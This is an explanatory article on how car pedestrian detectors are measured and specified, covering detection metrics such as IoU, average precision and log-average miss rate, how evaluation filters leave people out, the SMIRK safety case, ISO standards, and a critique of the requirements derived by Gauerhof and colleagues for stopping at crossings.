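# Pedestrian detection in cars: performance and robustness requirements, and what they show about safety

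## What does a pedestrian detector do in a car, and how can it cause harm?

A pedestrian detector is software that marks people in a car's sensor data, usually by drawing boxes around them in camera images. Other software uses those boxes to determine whether the car should slow down or stop. In an ordinary car, the detector supports pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB), a driver-assistance function that brakes by itself when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. A self-driving car needs the same kind of detector for almost everything it does near people.

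Modern detectors are neural networks. Engineers obtain their behaviour by adjusting millions of internal numbers until the output fits a large collection of example images, and no line of code states what a person looks like. Nobody can therefore read the program and conclude that it will find a child in a raincoat at dusk. Engineers have to state in advance, in numbers, how well the detector must perform, and then test whether it does. In the latest full official count for the United States, NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026), 7,080 pedestrians died in traffic crashes in 2024. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency.)

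### From the camera image to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). Forty metres ahead, a woman steps off the kerb and walks at 1.4 metres per second towards the car's path, which is 4 metres away from her. If neither changes speed or direction, they will collide in about 2.9 seconds. This interval is the time to collision (TTC).

The camera delivers images at a rate of, for example, ten per second. For each image, the detector outputs a set of boxes, each with a category ("pedestrian") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so a second component, the tracker, links detections of the same pedestrian across successive images and estimates her speed and direction. A prediction step then estimates her future path, in the simplest case by assuming she keeps the same speed and direction. A decision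 step compares her path with the car's, computes the time to collision (TTC), and triggers braking if it falls below a set limit.

Missed detections can be fatal when they occur in consecutive images, even if the same number would be harmless when scattered. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, an assumed value for dry asphalt, the car needs 12 metres to stop. It covers the other 28 metres in two seconds, during which the camera delivers 20 images. If the detector misses the woman in one or two of them, the car loses very little time. If it misses her in all 20, braking comes too late to prevent the impact but can still reduce the impact speed. A car that starts to brake 6 metres before her hits her at about 35 km/h.

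Some systems arrange this chain in a different order. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open PAEB system that runs only in a driving simulator and starts the chain with a radar. The radar tracks whatever is ahead, and a small program computes the TTC, assuming constant motion. When the TTC drops below 4 seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, which returns a yes or a no. After a yes, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of hand-written rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly, checks whether the result is plausible. If both checks pass, SMIRK brakes with full force.

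In this design, the detector can only accept or reject objects that the radar reports. A false detection on a roadside poster has no effect unless the radar also reports an object on a collision course. If the radar misses a person, the detector never checks for them, however good it is. The same error rate can therefore mean different risks in cars with different architectures, which is one reason a requirement written for one car cannot be applied unchanged to another.

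### Boxes, overlap and the four outcomes

To measure a detector, engineers need images in which somebody has already drawn the correct box around each pedestrian. They then compare the detector's boxes with the true ones. The usual yardstick is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If a true box is 50 pixels wide and 120 high, a predicted box of the same size placed 10 pixels too far to the right overlaps it by 4,800 pixels. Together the two boxes cover 7,200 pixels, so the IoU is 0.67. At 20 pixels too far, the IoU falls to 0.43. With the common threshold of 0.5, only the first prediction counts as a detection, although the second still covers three fifths of the true box.

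*Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the usual way to count a detector's correct detections and errors. A predicted box is a true positive if its IoU with a true box reaches the limit. It is a false positive if it matches no true box, or if the pedestrian already has a matching box. A pedestrian without a matching box is a false negative, or miss.

The fourth outcome would be the true negative, a place without a pedestrian where the detector correctly drew no box. Engineers can count true negatives for a program that gives one answer per image ("pedestrian" or "no pedestrian"), but a detector can put a box of any size anywhere, so the number of boxes it correctly left out has no natural limit. *Defect Detection in Photolithographic Patterns Using Deep Learning Models* (2025) gives the same reason for leaving out true negatives when a detector looks for flaws in chip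 patterns. If an engineer counted a million empty positions as true negatives in an image with four pedestrians, the detector could miss all four and still reach an accuracy of 99.9996%. The ordinary false-positive rate, which divides false alarms by the sum of false alarms and true negatives, also depends on this count, so engineers use false positives per image (FPPI) instead.

The overlap rule measures how well a box fits, but a car often does not need a tight fit. Borg and colleagues show three example images from SMIRK. In the first, the predicted box has an IoU of 0.9 and counts as correct. In the second, the predicted box is much smaller than the true box and the IoU is 0.3, apparently because a single stray pixel below the pedestrian's arm made the true box far too big. In the third, the predicted box is too large and the IoU is 0.4. The last two count as false positives, but each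 box contains a person, and braking would be correct if that person were in the car's path. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an introduction from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, says that a rough position may be enough if the car only has to know that somebody is there, but that a car that must steer past a moving person needs a close fit.

Conventions for counting errors also differ. A badly placed box usually counts as two errors, because the box is a false positive and the unmatched pedestrian is a miss. Borg and colleagues record a miss only if the detector draws no box at all, so they count the same event as one false positive. Miss rates from the two conventions are not comparable unless the errors are recounted under a single convention.

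### One image, four thresholds

Three ratios summarise the counts. Recall is the share of pedestrians that the detector found, and miss rate is the share that it missed. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct.

In an example street scene with four pedestrians, the detector proposes six boxes. Four of them fit the pedestrians well enough to pass the IoU limit. An adult in the lane gets a confidence score of 0.94, an adult at the kerb 0.81, a child half hidden by a parked car 0.47, and a distant man in dark clothes 0.22. The other two boxes wrongly mark a litter bin, with a score of 0.55, and a figure on a poster, with 0.30. Although these scores resemble probabilities, eight in ten boxes with a score of 0.8 do not necessarily contain a person.

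The detector does not pass on all six boxes. Engineers set a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box below it. With the threshold at 0.45, three pedestrians and the litter bin remain. Recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%; miss rate is 1 out of 4, or 25%; precision is 3 correct boxes out of 4, again 75%. Other thresholds give other results from the same network and the same image:

| Threshold | Pedestrians found | Missed | False boxes | Recall | Miss rate | Precision |
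|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.45 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 67% |

A higher threshold brings more misses and fewer false boxes, which *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) describes as lower recall and better precision. Recall can never rise when the threshold does, but precision only tends to improve. In this image, raising the threshold from 0.45 to 0.50 drops the child and keeps the litter bin, so recall and precision both get worse.

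A stated recall or miss rate is therefore incomplete without the threshold behind it, or without the number of false positives that came with it. (The log-average miss rate, a common research score, deals with this by averaging over a range of false-positive levels.)

### Missed pedestrians and ghost braking

Borg and colleagues held a workshop on how SMIRK could hurt people and identified two hazards. The first is a missed pedestrian, where the system does not brake for someone in the car's path. The second is ghost braking, where the system brakes hard when no collision is imminent. This can throw the car's occupants forward and give the driver behind no time to react.

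The group rated each hazard for severity and for controllability, meaning the chance that the driver can still prevent the harm. They rated a missed pedestrian very high for severity and high for controllability, because the driver can brake. They rated ghost braking high for severity, with death possible, and very low for controllability, because the driver cannot counteract a full emergency stop once it has begun.

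The controllability rating for the missed pedestrian is open to objection, because PAEB exists for the moments when the driver has not reacted, and a distracted driver is a poor safeguard. The rating makes more sense as a comparison with a car that has no PAEB. When the system misses someone, the driver is in roughly the same position as without it, whereas ghost braking is a danger the system introduces. This comparison weakens if drivers come to rely on the system and watch the road less.

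Both hazards depend on the same threshold. Lowering it lets the detector report more half-hidden or distant people, but also more objects, such as litter bins, that it mistakes for people. Borg and colleagues ran the trained detector on 27,843 validation images and found that a threshold of 0.448 held false positives to one per thousand images. That threshold also determined the miss rate, and only a better detector or different data could have improved both rates at once. At ten images per second, one false box per thousand images would mean one every 100 seconds if the detector ran all the time. SMIRK runs it only after a radar alarm, so far fewer false boxes can trigger braking.

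Extra checks also shift the balance between ghost braking and missed pedestrians. SMIRK's test for unfamiliar images exists to prevent ghost braking, but it can also reject a real pedestrian. Once the test has classed an object as an anomaly, later images cannot reverse that decision. The designers want this for a litter bin, but for a person in unusual clothing it would turn one error into the unbroken run of misses that makes an impact unavoidable.

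How serious each hazard is depends on who is driving. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels. SMIRK is at Level 1, driver assistance, where the system controls either steering or speed and a human does the rest. At Level 2 the system controls both, but the human must still supervise. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving within its stated conditions. A Level 3 car may signal a person to take over, but a pedestrian the detector has missed will not trigger that signal, and a Level 4 car is designed to work without anyone taking over. The argument that the driver can still brake therefore no longer holds, and a threshold that was defensible in an assistance system may be far too high for an automated car with the same detector.

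### Stated conditions, safety cases and standards

A miss rate also depends on where and when somebody measured it. Engineers therefore define an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, light and speeds for which they design the system. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small and covers only single-lane asphalt roads in open countryside, at up to 70 km/h, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. It allows no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen in other conditions. According to NHTSA, 76% of pedestrian deaths in 2024 occurred in the dark and 84% in urban areas.

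Limits can apply to pedestrians as well as to the road. Fraunhofer's examples are a height between 50 and 250 centimetres, a distance between 3 and 50 metres, and less than half of the body hidden. A range of 50 metres is ample at 50 km/h, but at 100 km/h, with the same deceleration as before, the car needs about 48 metres just to stop. A detector with that range is therefore in effect limited to slower roads.

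The ODD also sets the scope of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A safety case divides a claim about the system into smaller claims and supports each with evidence such as test results, data specifications and review records. Borg and colleagues kept SMIRK's domain small so that they could complete the argument for its machine-learning component, which still relies on 34 separate items. An argument for sunny country roads does not support using the same detector in a city at night.

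Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guide such arguments for cars. ISO 26262 covers faults: broken hardware, such as a loose camera connector, and design errors in hardware or software, such as a bug that deletes boxes. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, its controllability and how often the situation arises, and the rating determines how rigorous development must be.

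A detector can also work as designed and still miss a man in a dark coat. ISO 26262 is of little help here because nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such insufficient performance and foreseeable misuse by drivers, but not deliberate attacks. Engineers following it reduce the risk from known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. Borg and colleagues followed a draft of the standard before ISO published it in 2022.

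ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It applies the concerns of the two older standards to components that learn from data, where a gap in the training images may cause a dangerous error, and it extends the safety argument from data collection to monitoring after release. None of the three documents sets a miss rate for pedestrian detectors, so engineers applying ISO/PAS 8800 must still choose such figures themselves. Vehicle regulations test the braking of the whole car and also leave the detector's miss rate to the manufacturer.

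## What do the usual detection scores measure?

In the example street scene, one network reached a recall of 50% or 100%, depending on the confidence threshold. To rank networks, researchers run through all the thresholds and average the results instead of fixing one threshold, because a confidence of 0.6 from one network does not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Average precision (AP) averages precision over recall. The log-average miss rate (LAMR), long the standard score in pedestrian research, averages the miss rate over a range of false positives per image (FPPI).

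### Average precision

To compute AP for the street scene, we sort the six boxes by confidence: the adult in the lane (0.94), the adult at the kerb (0.81), the litter bin (0.55), the child (0.47), the poster (0.30) and the distant man (0.22). Then we go down the list and, at each pedestrian, calculate the precision of the boxes so far. It is 1/1 at the first adult, 2/2 at the second, 3/4 at the child and 4/6 at the distant man. AP is the mean of these four values, 0.85. A pedestrian without a box contributes zero, so AP would drop to 0.69 if the detector had not proposed a box for the distant man. For a whole data set, researchers put the boxes from all images into one list and do the same. Some benchmarks first smooth the curve of precision against recall and get slightly different values.

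AP also depends on how closely a box must fit. AP50 is AP with an IoU limit of 0.5. The scoring rules of COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, average AP over ten limits from 0.50 to 0.95. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) describes a small detector for crowded scenes and reports results on CityPersons, a widely used set of 5,000 urban street images. The same network on the same images scores 62.1% for AP50 and 38.6% for the COCO average.

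A drawback of AP for cars is that precision depends on how many pedestrians are present. Suppose a detector draws 100 false boxes in 1,000 images from each of two streets. Its precision is 90% on a busy street where it also finds 900 pedestrians, but 50% on a quiet street where it finds 100. The car has to handle the same number of false boxes on both streets, and FPPI is 0.1 on both.

### The log-average miss rate

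LAMR came out of an attempt to standardize how researchers test pedestrian detectors. In *Pedestrian Detection* (2011), Dollár, Wojek and colleagues ran sixteen existing detectors through the same evaluation program. Their main test material was the Caltech data set, ten hours of video from a car driving around Los Angeles, in which annotators had drawn 350,000 boxes around some 2,300 people. Until then, many researchers had tested their detectors on small cut-out pictures, some with a person in them and some without. Dollár and colleagues found that results on cut-outs correlated only weakly with results on full images, and that the ranking of the detectors changed substantially between the two.

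They plotted miss rate against FPPI and gave a practical reason for preferring this to precision and recall: in a car there is usually an upper limit on tolerable false positives per image, however many pedestrians there are. To get a single number from the curve, they read off the miss rate at nine FPPI values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. TU Delft, which hosts the later EuroCity Persons benchmark, gives the formula with the same number of points:

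LAMR = exp [ (ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) ÷ 9 ]

Here m₁ to m₉ are the nine miss rates. For each FPPI value, the evaluation program takes the threshold that comes closest to that value without exceeding it. An invented detector might have this curve:

| FPPI | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 40% | 32% | 25% | 20% | 16% | 13% | 10% | 8% | 6% |

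The nine logarithms add up to −16.57, so their mean is −1.84. Since exp(−1.84) is 0.159, the LAMR is 15.9%. The ordinary mean of the nine miss rates is 18.9%. The LAMR is close to the miss rate at 0.1 FPPI, in the middle of the range, and Dollár and colleagues observed the same for real curves. They preferred the average because it is more stable than the miss rate at a single point.

Because the LAMR averages logarithms, the same proportional cut in the miss rate has the same effect on the score at any of the averaged points. Halving the miss rate at 0.01 FPPI, from 40% to 20%, brings the LAMR down to 14.7%, and so does halving it at 1 FPPI, from 6% to 3%. The detector finds 20 more people in every hundred after the first change, but only three more after the second. A miss rate of zero at any one point would make the LAMR zero, unless the software substitutes a small positive number.

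LAMR is suitable for ranking detectors on a shared data set because researchers do not have to agree on a threshold and cannot improve a detector's score by reporting only its most favourable one. However, a detector in a car runs at one threshold, and two detectors with the same LAMR can have very different miss rates there.

### The FPPI range on the road

A camera that delivers 30 images a second produces 108,000 images an hour. At 0.01 FPPI, the strictest point in the LAMR range, the detector draws 1,080 false boxes an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. At 1 FPPI, it draws 30 every second. SMIRK's limit of one false box per thousand images is a tenth of the lowest rate included in the LAMR, so the LAMR does not measure how many people a detector misses at that limit.

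These counts apply before tracking or any other filter. A tracker can discard a box that appears in one image and is gone in the next, and many false boxes lie well away from the car's path. False boxes also tend to repeat, since a litter bin that resembles a person in one image will probably resemble one in the next. There are therefore fewer separate false alarms per hour than false boxes, but the ones that persist are the hardest for a tracker to reject.

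LAMR does not measure whether a detector keeps detecting the same person over time. Dollár and colleagues scored every 30th image of a video recorded at 30 images a second, mainly because some of the detectors were slow. With one image per second, nobody can tell whether a detector lost a person for a thirtieth of a second or for the whole second, a difference that is decisive for braking.

### Whom the filters leave out

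Published LAMR figures rarely cover all the pedestrians in a data set. The usual headline figure for CityPersons covers only its "reasonable" subset, which contains people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Everyone else is marked as an "ignore region", where finding or missing a person does not affect the score. If these people were deleted from the reference data instead, correct detections of them would count as false positives.

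The Caltech evaluation always treats four groups as ignore regions: people under 20 pixels tall, people cut off by the edge of the image, figures the annotators could not identify with certainty, and crowds that share a single box. The edge rule also covers someone who steps into view right beside the car. On EuroCity Persons, TU Delft ignores people behind glass and people who are sitting or lying, so a detector's score is no worse if it never finds a person who has fallen in the road.

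A minimum height in pixels also excludes short people at closer distances than tall people. With the Caltech camera, height in pixels is roughly 1,000 times true height divided by distance. An adult of 1.8 metres is 50 pixels tall at 36 metres, and a child of 1.1 metres is 50 pixels tall at 22 metres. A car travelling at 55 km/h covers those distances in 2.4 and 1.4 seconds. Between 22 and 36 metres, a test with a 50-pixel minimum includes the adult but leaves out a child standing next to them.

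Occlusion matters even more, because it is so common. More than 70% of the people in the Caltech videos were at least partly hidden at some moment. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, collected published CityPersons results by subset. Two detectors, F2DNet and APD, had nearly equal LAMRs on the reasonable subset, at 8.7% and 8.8%. On people less than 65% visible, F2DNet had an LAMR of 32.6% and APD 46.6%. The reasonable-subset scores alone would not help an engineer choose between them for streets lined with parked cars.

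Labels can also include too many people. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street data sets, points out that Caltech's pedestrian labels include some people no car could hit, such as a person walking through an enclosed bridge above the street.

### Sorting the errors by kind

Feifel and colleagues objected to the reasonable subset on safety grounds. The visible share of a person is estimated by comparing two rectangles, and this crude method can exclude somebody standing directly in front of the car. The subset also includes many people who are far away. According to the camera data in their paper, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 190 pixels high at 22 metres and would still be 50 pixels high at more than 80 metres.

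They proposed sorting pedestrians with the help of pixel-by-pixel labels, which exist for the same images. Three categories hold people who are substantially hidden by objects, by other people, or by both. The clearly visible remainder is divided into foreground and background, and the dividing line comes from braking distance. For an automated car at 30 km/h, the group added up:

- the distance needed to stop on a slippery road (friction coefficient 0.3), 12 metres
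- the distance covered in 0.4 seconds of processing, rounded up to 4 metres
- an allowance of 4 metres for the position of the car's front and 2 metres in reserve

This makes 22 metres, and anyone clearly visible who appears at least 190 pixels tall counts as foreground.

False positives also fall into three categories. A scale error is a box centred in about the right place but of the wrong size. A localisation error overlaps a real person with an IoU of at least 0.25. Everything else is a "ghost detection", a box with no person near it. SMIRK's two badly fitting boxes, with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.4, would not be ghost detections under this scheme.

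The filtered LAMR is computed like the ordinary one, except that the miss rate covers a single category, such as the foreground. In a second version, ghost detections per image replace FPPI at the nine points. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, eleven for each of four network designs, and compared the average scores (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| Network design | LAMR, reasonable subset | Filtered LAMR, foreground, ghosts only |
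|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% (9.0–9.2) | 1.6% (1.2–2.0) |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% (10.1–10.8) | 2.8% (2.5–3.1) |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% (10.7–11.3) | 2.2% (1.9–2.4) |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% (11.2–12.1) | 1.9% (1.2–2.5) |

The design with the second-best ordinary LAMR was the worst in the foreground, and the design with the worst LAMR could not be distinguished from the best one there. But the foreground group has only 348 people, so each miss shifts the miss rate by 0.29 percentage points. The researchers also chose which version of each network to keep by its score on the same 500 images they used for the final comparison, which tends to inflate all the figures somewhat.

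For each detector, Feifel and colleagues looked for the highest threshold at which it missed as few foreground pedestrians as it could. In 37 of the 44 cases it missed nobody, and in the other seven it missed at most one person. At this setting, even the detector with the fewest ghost detections produced 0.48 per image, which at 30 images a second would come to about 52,000 an hour before tracking. Neither the ordinary nor the filtered LAMR predicted how many ghost detections a detector would produce at this setting. The miss-rate curves lie close together in the middle, where both scores take their average, and spread apart at the ends. Feifel and colleagues concluded that engineers have to determine the threshold separately for every trained network, since even repeated training runs of one design differed widely.

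Feifel's dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), develops the scheme further. It takes distances from depth data instead of pixel height, so a child and an adult at the same spot belong to the same zone. The foreground ends at 24 metres and the background at 48 metres, which Feifel gives as the stopping distances from 30 and 50 km/h. The printed formula and values yield 22 and 45 metres, so the zones are slightly larger than the calculation requires. People beyond 48 metres no longer affect the filtered scores.

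Feifel also used the new score during training to decide which version of a network to keep. After this retraining, the foreground score that counts only ghosts as false positives improved for all four designs, for MDLA from 2.61% to 1.16%. The background score that counts all false positives worsened for all four, for MDLA from 4.10% to 5.07%. A developer who selects networks by their foreground score therefore gains safety near the car but may lose some farther away, where a faster car would already have to react.

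The foreground contains 416 clearly visible people, so missing one of them gives a miss rate of 0.24%. The best foreground score in this comparison, 0.08% for a network built on HRNet, is an average below that rate. This is possible only if the detector missed nobody at some of the nine points and the software replaced the zero with a tiny number. The score then depends heavily on that number, so we can learn very little about safety from the difference between 0.08% and the 0.13% that the same design scored before retraining.

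Much of the dissertation is about networks whose reasoning people can inspect, including one that recognises pedestrians by head, torso, arms and legs. Feifel compared this network with a conventional one on computer-generated street scenes. At 0.1 ghost detections per image, the body-part network missed fewer foreground pedestrians, 2.06% against 2.26%. At 1 false positive per image, counting false positives of every kind, it missed more, 1.92% against 1.73%. Each difference is about four people out of 2,083. Which network is better therefore depends on which false positives matter, and an engineer has to decide that before looking at the results.

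### How matching rules change the count

All of these scores are calculated from counts of hits, misses and false positives, and the counts depend on rules that publications often don't state. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) lists the decisions a tester has to make for the counts to be meaningful.

The tester has to choose how to match detections to real objects. If a detector marks only the rear end of a long truck ahead, its box overlaps too little with the truck's full outline. Under common rules, the tester then records a false positive and a miss, even though the detector found the part the car might hit. A second box on the same pedestrian normally counts as a false positive, but not if the tester allows several boxes to match one person. For crowds, Feifel's scheme matches a box that fits both a clearly visible person and someone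 partly hidden behind them to the visible person.

Some benchmarks match by distance instead of overlap. On nuScenes, a data set with camera, radar and laser-scanner recordings, a tracked object counts as correct if its centre lies within 2 metres of the true position on the ground and its category is right. An error of that size is modest for a truck, but it can place a pedestrian on the pavement when they are actually in the lane, and the result would still count as correct.

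Testers also choose which area counts towards the score. For example, they may exclude everything more than 20 metres from the road, so that a detector is not penalised for missing people who are irrelevant to the car's driving. Hoss warns that an excluded pedestrian may be running towards the junction.

If a detector loses a pedestrian in one image out of twenty, a strict tester records a miss, while another may disregard the gap after showing that it does not affect the driving. The results can also leave out computing time, because testers often assign each detection to the moment when the camera took the image, even if the network needed another 0.3 seconds to produce it. At 50 km/h the car covers 4.2 metres in that time.

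Hoss applied the checklist to one of his earlier tests, in which a drone had supplied the reference positions, and found several rules that he and his colleagues had never published. One was to analyse objects only while nothing blocked the view of them. When a safety requirement sets a miss rate, such a rule matters as much as the number itself. Hoss adds that even a perfectly defined count does not show which results are dangerous, because a correct detection with a badly wrong speed can cause a crash, while a miss far from the car's path may have no effect.

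### Current scores and how well they transfer

The public LAMR rankings have changed little in recent years. The best entry on the EuroCity Persons leaderboard dates from March 2020, with an LAMR of 4.2% on the reasonable subset, 21.6% on partly hidden people and 13.9% on all the people the benchmark counts. The newest entry, from January 2024, ranks far from the top. For CityPersons, the best result in the comparison in Feifel's dissertation is still F2DNet's 8.7% from 2022. Manufacturers don't have to submit their detectors to such rankings, so the lack of change is little evidence about the detectors in new cars.

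Recent papers often focus on small, fast networks, and their scores are hard to compare with older ones. *DensePed-Lite*, published in September 2026, reports a recall of 52.9% and a precision of 79.7% on CityPersons. The corresponding miss rate of 47.1% is not directly comparable with an LAMR of 8.7%, because it applies to a single threshold, follows COCO's rules and omits the "reasonable" filter. The detector also works on images reduced to 640 by 640 pixels. If the reduction keeps the proportions of the 2,048-pixel-wide originals, a pedestrian 50 pixels tall shrinks to about 16. *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025) reports an LAMR of 69.27% on CityPersons for another small network, which needs 30 milliseconds per image. That figure is comparable with F2DNet's only if both refer to the same subset.

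Newer networks still have difficulty detecting occluded people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested eight detectors, including two sizes of the general-purpose YOLOv12, and found that occlusion consistently raised their miss rates.

A detector that scores well on one data set can also score much lower on another. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), researchers trained the detector YOLOv7 on one set of driving images and tested it on another. After training on BDD100K alone, it reached an AP of 64.1% on KITTI. After training on KITTI alone, it reached 11.1% on BDD100K, 56.2 percentage points lower than when it was trained on images from BDD100K itself. The researchers started every network from random values to isolate the effect of the training data. Developers normally start from a network already trained on millions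 of other images, so the drop in practice may be smaller.

More training images do not necessarily help. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a set of paired infrared and colour images, compared several data sets by training the same small network on each and testing it on the others. One of them, LLVIP, was far larger than most of the others, but the networks trained on it did poorly on the other sets.

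Part of such a drop may come from the test rather than the detector. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) notes that data sets differ in their categories as well as in their streets and cameras, so transfer results mix the effects of unfamiliar images and inconsistent labels. If one data set labels seated people as pedestrians and another does not, a detector trained on the first will be marked wrong on the second for detecting them. To tell the two effects apart, engineers have to relabel a sample of the new images under the old rules and score the detector again.

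## How was "stop for pedestrians at a crossing" turned into numbers?

No standard sets a miss rate, so engineers have to derive their figures from what the car must do. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), from the car-parts supplier Bosch and the University of York in England, did this in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. They began with one requirement for the whole car, which they call Ego: "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." They used it to derive five requirements for the detector and fourteen for its training data. Then they trained a detector on public images and checked which requirements they could show were met.

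### Five requirements for the detector

In the scenario, the car drives itself through British towns in daylight and changing weather. A stereo camera behind the windscreen takes 30 images per second. The group worded the requirements to apply equally to neural networks and conventional software.

| Label | Requirement | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| RQ1 | When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position | The car needs about 50 metres to stop comfortably from 60 km/h |
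| RQ1.1 | The detector misses no pedestrian in more than 1 of 5 images | Limited computing power may cause misses, and the next component ignores changes that last a single image |
| RQ1.2 | The reported position is within 50 cm of the true one | The group judged this a sufficient safety margin |
| RQ2 | The detector performs as required in all situations within the operational design domain (ODD) | Outside the ODD, the car switches to a fail-safe mode or to manual driving |
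| RQ3 | The detector performs as required despite defined component failures | Parts degrade with use; camera lenses, for example, pick up scratches |

"Close to the crossing" means within one metre of it. The group assume anyone this close intends to cross, and accept that the car will sometimes stop for people who don't. A prediction step could later rule out people walking away.

None of the five requirements limits false positives. Gauerhof and colleagues mention that the car should also not stop unnecessarily, but leave this out of the example. A detector that drew boxes all over every crossing, even an empty one, would miss nobody and could pass RQ1. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the York researchers, includes a limit on false positives in its stop sign example. It requires the detector to find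 a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it, and the probability of a false stop sign to be less than 1% per image. At 30 images per second, that still allows a false sign every few seconds, so the car would need further filtering before it acted on one.

### Where the 50 metres comes from

Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 km/h every second. At that rate, a car travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) stops in three seconds. Its average speed while braking is half its initial speed, so it covers 25 metres, whereas the group gives a figure of 50 metres.

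Without braking, the car would cover 50 metres in three seconds. To stop within that distance, it would need to decelerate at about 2.8 metres per second squared, half the 5.6 that the group assumed. The group may have multiplied the full speed by the braking time by mistake, or may have wanted a reserve for processing and for the brakes to respond. The paper doesn't explain the figure, but it describes 50 metres as the minimum distance at which the car must decide to stop, which makes a deliberate reserve unlikely.

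How much margin there is depends on how hard the car may brake. The longer it takes to start braking after the 50-metre mark, the harder it has to brake to stop before the crossing:

| Delay before braking | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 41.7 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 33.3 m | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 25 m | 5.6 m/s² |

At the group's braking rate of 5.6 metres per second squared, the car has 1.5 seconds, or 45 images, to spare if the detector finds the pedestrian late. But that rate is more than half the acceleration of gravity, and few passengers would call it comfortable. At 2.8 metres per second squared, the car has no time to spare, and the detector must find the pedestrian before the car reaches the 50-metre mark. The requirement therefore leaves a fair margin for avoiding a collision, but little for the gentle stop that the group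 used to justify it.

A second difficulty is that RQ1 applies at only one moment, when the car is 50 metres away. At a constant 60 km/h the car takes three seconds to reach the crossing, and in that time a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 4.2 metres. Somebody three metres from the crossing at that moment is outside the one-metre zone, but can be in front of the car when it arrives. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that people more than a metre away don't intend to cross before the car gets there. To include everyone who could reach the crossing at walking pace, the zone would have to extend more than four metres.

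A real detector would keep running after the 50-metre mark and would probably find such a person in later images, but it could meet the requirements without doing so. The stop-sign example by Paterson and colleagues avoids this problem because its 95% figure applies to all images within 80 metres.

### Half a metre and one image in five

A position error within the 50 cm limit can make a pedestrian inside the one-metre zone appear to be outside it. A detector may report a woman standing 0.8 metres from the crossing as 1.3 metres away. RQ1.2 allows this error, but the car will treat her as someone who isn't going to cross. To allow for the permitted error, the software would have to stop for anyone reported within 1.5 metres.

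The limit is also much harder to meet for distance than for sideways position. Gardner Business Media describes a Bosch stereo camera with the same image size as the one in the study, 1,280 by 960 pixels, and a horizontal field of view of 50 degrees. According to Automotive World, its two lenses are 12 cm apart. A stereo camera works out distance from how far an object shifts between the left and right images. With these figures and no lens distortion, a person 50 metres away shifts by about 3.3 pixels. If the person moves half a metre farther away, that shift changes by only 0.03 pixels, whereas a move of half a metre sideways changes their position in each image by about 14 pixels.

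The camera can easily estimate a person's position across the road to within 50 cm, but along the road an error of a tenth of a pixel shifts the estimate by 1.5 metres, enough to put someone waiting at the kerb outside the one-metre zone. Engineers can improve the estimate by using other information, such as where the person's feet touch the road or where a map places the crossing. RQ1.2 does not distinguish between the two directions.

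RQ1.1, on missed images, could mean that the detector misses a pedestrian at most once in any five successive images, or that it misses the pedestrian in at most 20% of all images. Under the second reading, a detector could miss a pedestrian for 60 images in a row if he was visible for 300. At 30 images per second, that is two seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 33 metres. The reason given for the requirement supports the first reading, since the next component ignores only changes that last a single image.

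That reason explains why an isolated miss is tolerable, but not why the limit is one in five rather than one in ten. Gauerhof and colleagues don't connect the figure to any acceptable number of failures on the road. Paterson and colleagues start from such a number. They suggest asking how many stop signs a careful and competent human driver would miss in 1,000 miles, then accounting for how many signs the car meets over that distance and how many images it takes of each.

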